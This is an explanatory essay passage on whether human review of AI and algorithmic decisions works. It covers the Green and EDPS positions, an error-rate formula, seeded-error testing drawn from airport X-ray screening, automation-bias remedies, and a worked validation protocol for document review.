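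Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws like these are based on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to algorithms or override them in the wrong cases. He also argued that requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and can blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

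Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. In the officer's case, the agency would have to show in advance that someone with 63 seconds per claim can find the AI's errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more hopeful. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that adding a person often achieves nothing, but attributes many failures to the conditions that person works under. It adopts four requirements from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

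Poland's job centres lacked several of these. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. The EDPS uses the case to show what employers must change, though Green could also cite it as another failure of human oversight.

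Better training and screens won't help if reviewers share their employer's wrong priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

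For this reason the paper also draws on Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the overseers, involve more than one person in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People could also challenge the results in court. Laux accepts that this would not remove all risk, and the EDPS adds that it may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased.

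The two sides are closer than they first appear. The EDPS also warns that human oversight can legitimise defective systems, and says regulators should ban systems that violate fundamental rights rather than require a human reviewer. Both want evidence that human review works before an agency relies on it. They differ mainly on how often good conditions will produce good review, and the paper gives many more examples of failure than of success.

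Green's first criticism is too broad if it means people can never add anything. The radiologists at Northwell found about 15% of the confirmed clots without the AI's help, but they were specialists examining the scans themselves, while the officer may see only a summary. The criticism also applies less to a person who hears an appeal, because the claimant can point out the mistake and supply facts the AI never had.

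## How can an organisation make human review work and prove that it does?

The most direct evidence that human review works is that fewer labels are wrong after the review than before. Review doesn't guarantee this, because reviewers also change some labels that were right.

### When review reduces errors

For yes-or-no labels, the error rate after review is:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

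Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct labels that reviewers change. The first part of the formula gives the errors reviewers miss, and the second gives the errors they introduce.

Suppose an AI gets 3% of 10,000 labels wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those 300 errors.

| Right labels wrongly changed (f) | Errors missed | New errors | Error rate after review |
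|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 180 | 97 | 2.8% |
| 1.5% | 180 | 146 | 3.3% |

If f is 1%, the organisation pays people to check 10,000 labels and ends up with only 23 fewer errors. If f is 1.5%, it ends up with more errors than it started with. The review breaks even when f = ec / (1 − e), which is 1.2% here. If a better AI reduced e to 1%, the break-even value of f would fall to 0.4%. A review that used to reduce errors can therefore start to increase them when the AI improves, even if the reviewers work as well as before.

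The formula counts misses and false positives equally, which may be wrong for a document review. Suppose people read all 96,000 discarded documents in the earlier example, find 40% of the 600 relevant ones and wrongly mark 1% of the others as relevant. Errors rise from 600 to 1,314. But if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false positive, the weighted total falls from 6,000 to 4,554.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

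An organisation can measure c by placing known wrong labels, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Airports routinely use a similar test for the officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage. Software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. If the officer does, the software reveals the test, and the officer examines the bag again without the added image.

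The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for these tests. The software must give no sign that a test image is coming, and must tell officers afterwards if they missed one. Each officer must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the approved collections of test images.

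The tests seem to measure a real skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their baggage, and officers found 79% of these items. Officers who did better on the test images were also more likely to find the real items.

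About 100 test images per officer were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the officers found fewer than 90% of the images on average. Above that average, good officers were harder to tell from very good ones, and the airport would have needed up to 189 images for each officer. Buser and colleagues recommend more precise measurements if the results have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining. At 100 per person, an organisation might need 1,000 seeded errors to roughly compare ten document reviewers, although the figure for X-ray images may not apply exactly to documents.

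Fewer seeded errors are enough to judge the team as a whole. If reviewers catch 40 of 100, the Wilson interval for c is 31% to 50%. With e at 3% and f at 1%, the error rate after review could be from 2.5% to slightly over 3%. The review probably helps, but the test can't rule out that it achieves nothing.

### Making the seeds realistic and removing them

Seeded errors have to resemble the AI's real errors, or the organisation will measure the wrong skill. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 test images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Threats in such images are generally easier to spot, so the test probably overstates how many real threats officers find. Officers might also learn to look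 for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons.

Labels have the same problem. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most simple slips but missed most values that broke the rules for what to count. If most of the AI's real errors were of the second kind, an organisation that seeded only simple slips would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Real errors that a blind review found in earlier batches make better seeds, though they still leave out errors nobody has recognised, such as mistakes on documents that use an unknown code name.

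The organisation must restore the correct labels after the test. Otherwise, the 60 seeded errors that reviewers missed in the example would remain in the results, and each could cause a document to be wrongly withheld or a benefit to be wrongly refused. The organisation should keep a list of the seeds where reviewers can't see it, prevent any seeded label from taking effect, and confirm that all 100 labels have been corrected before it releases anything. It must also exclude the seeds when it calculates the AI's error rate.

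Seeding errors may also improve the review by reducing the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare things. If an organisation stops seeding after a month, its reviewers may then catch fewer of the real errors.

### Checking the reviewers' changes and the final labels

To measure f, which seeded errors don't measure, a second person can judge every label the reviewers changed, mixed with unchanged ones so that it isn't obvious which are which. In the example with f at 1%, the reviewers change 217 labels, and the second person would find that 97 of these were right before the change.

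A blind second review of a random sample measures the final error rate directly, but showing that the first review made a difference requires a large sample. In a sample of 1,000 labels from the same example, the reviewers would have corrected about 12 labels and introduced errors in about 10. That gap could easily be due to chance.

A later audit may reveal errors that both reviewers missed, because it can use facts that neither of them had, such as the outcome of an appeal or a document that turned up elsewhere. But appeals only uncover errors that somebody knew about and could contest, so the audit should also include cases where nobody complained.

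### What indirect signs reveal

Software can record signs of careless review without any extra reading.

| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | How reviewers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers who change nothing although the AI is known to make errors | Careful reviewers of an accurate AI also change little | Change some labels at random |
| Time per item | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the document | A document may be open while nobody is reading it | Leave documents open |
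| Differences between reviewers | Someone who changes far fewer labels than colleagues with similar items | All the reviewers may be equally careless | Match the colleagues' usual rate |

A target for the override rate can make the labels worse. Suppose managers require reviewers to change 3% of labels, and the reviewers in the example meet the target by changing another 83 at random. Nearly all of those labels were right, so the number of errors rises from 277 to about 357, which is more than the 300 the AI made on its own.

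Time per item is most useful for detecting reviews that can't have been genuine, such as those at Cigna that reportedly took 1.2 seconds per claim. A longer time proves little, since people can read a document and still accept a wrong label.

An organisation can compare reviewers fairly only if it assigns items to them at random. If one reviewer then changes 4 of 2,000 labels and another changes 44, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The first may be approving labels without checking them, or the second may be misreading the definition. Giving both the same set of items, some deliberately mislabelled and others with labels known to be right, would help to show who is making mistakes.

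### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A remedy that works in one setting may therefore fail in another.

One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people making decisions about food. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, so reviewers might look for ways around them.

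Reviewers who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can still abandon a right answer afterwards. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 decisions by 46 physicians who used a tool that cited medical sources. The tool raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and physicians adopted its correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had first got wrong, but some gave up correct answers when the tool was wrong.

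If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, an organisation can measure how often wrong advice leads them to drop a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes this measure. But recording a first answer takes extra work, about 50% more in the Polish study.

### Choosing a label instead of approving one

A reviewer who can approve 50 labels with one click doesn't have to read any of them. Requiring a choice for each item prevents batch approval, but there is little evidence that it makes people resist a visible suggestion. The New York annotators had to make a choice for each item, and GPT-4 still influenced them.

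Agreeing with the AI should take a reviewer the same effort as disagreeing, because extra work discourages corrections. An organisation could require a short quotation from the document for either answer, but this would slow down every decision.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The 46 physicians in the study resisted wrong advice less when they thought the citations supported it. The same paper mentions earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an LLM's answers.

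The medical education review also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. A link to the exact passage the AI relied on may therefore be more useful than a paragraph of reasons, because the reviewer can check it in seconds. The link won't help the reviewer find a relevant passage that the AI overlooked.

### Training, experience and workload

General training in AI is not enough, as the Pakistani trial of trained physicians showed. Experience helps more, but it doesn't fully prevent errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among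 very experienced ones.

Training reviewers in what the labels mean may be more useful, since many people in the emissions experiment didn't know the rules well enough to recognise an error. Reviewers can also learn from seeded errors if they see the right answer afterwards. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers found a growing share of the test images over the four years, though they may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images.

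Workload limits are common in aviation. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes the EU rule that officers should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10 minutes. Research on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

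A break rule can also backfire if the quota stays the same. The benefits officer in the earlier example had 63 seconds for each of her 400 files. If she spent a third of her day on other work, she would have 42 seconds for each. An organisation should first measure how long it takes to read a typical file properly, then set the quota to fit.

### The trial of a nudge with 72 physicians

Another remedy is to tell reviewers when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this idea. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

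Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a "nudge", which combined ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests with a traffic light based on how confident three LLMs were in the recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

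Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show by itself how often the nudge led physicians to reject wrong advice. The physicians saw both parts together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

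The traffic light may work less well on errors that LLMs make naturally. Researchers inserted the errors used in the trial, and other models may have recognised them easily. Leading models make many of the same mistakes, and if all three were confident in the same wrong label, a green light would encourage the reviewer to accept it. An organisation that uses such a signal should therefore show reviewers some seeded errors with green lights.

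### A protocol for 100,000 documents

The following protocol applies these methods to the AI that marked 4,000 of 100,000 documents as relevant and discarded 96,000. The results are invented.

1. Two experts write a definition of "relevant" with examples of borderline documents. Each labels the same 200 documents from outside the collection, and they revise the definition where they disagree.
2. The team fixes the model and the prompt, runs the AI once and saves its labels.
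3. Before anyone sees results, the team sets an acceptance rule. The lower end of the 95% interval for recall, after human review, must be at least 70%.
4. The team draws a random sample of 400 marked and 4,800 discarded documents. It adds 100 seeded documents from outside the collection, which it knows to be relevant but which the AI discarded in trial runs. Readers label all 5,300 blind, in random order. A second expert relabels 300 of them, including some on which the reader and the AI agreed.
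5. Other reviewers read all 4,000 marked documents and choose "relevant" or "not relevant" for each. They can't approve documents in batches, and they don't know which ones are in the sample.
6. The team validates again, with a new sample, if the model, the prompt, the definition or the type of document changes.
7. For every document, the team records the AI's label, the model and prompt, who read it and when, whether that person saw the AI's label, and what they decided.

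The blind sample includes seeds because relevant documents are rarest among the discarded ones, and readers are most likely to overlook them there. Suppose the readers find 90 of the 100 seeds and 27 relevant documents among the 4,800 discarded ones. Each of the 27 stands for 20 documents, so the team estimates that the AI missed 540. Since the readers seem to overlook one relevant document in ten, the team raises the estimate to 600. This correction is reliable only to the extent that the seeds resemble the relevant documents the AI actually missed.

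The readers also judge 300 of the 400 marked documents relevant. If they are right, the team can test the reviewers in step 5 without adding seeds there. Suppose the reviewers rejected 90 of the 100 irrelevant documents and 15 of the 300 relevant ones. Then c is 90%, f is 5%, and the error rate among the marked documents falls from 25% to about 6%.

The 15 rejected documents represent 150, so the review leaves about 2,850 of the 3,600 relevant documents in the release. Without the reviewers in step 5, recall would have been 83%, so the team gave up some recall for a large gain in precision. Recall is now 79%, with an interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The review passes because the lower end of the interval is above 70%. If it had been below 70%, the team would have had to correct the problem and draw a new sample.

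The estimate of hours assumes three minutes to read a document blind and two minutes to check one that the AI has marked.

| Task | Documents read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the definition (two experts) | 400 | 20 |
| Writing and discussing the definition | – | 10 |
| Blind reading of the sample and seeds | 5,300 | 265 |
| Second reading | 300 | 15 |
| Review of the marked documents | 4,000 | 133 |
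| Total | 10,000 | 443 |

Reading the whole collection blind would take 5,000 hours. The total doesn't include the time to find the seeds, run the software or repeat a failed validation. It also depends heavily on how long readers spend on the discarded documents, and falls to 283 hours if they need only one minute for each.

The team then tells the people who receive the documents what it did:

"An AI sorted 100,000 documents, marking 4,000 as relevant and discarding 96,000. Lawyers read all 4,000 and a random sample of 4,800 from the discarded documents. No person has read the other 91,200. We estimate that we found 79% of the relevant documents (95% interval: 74% to 85%)."

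An employer could use the same protocol to measure how well an AI sorts job applications, but the employer should tell applicants when the AI rejected them without anyone reading their files.
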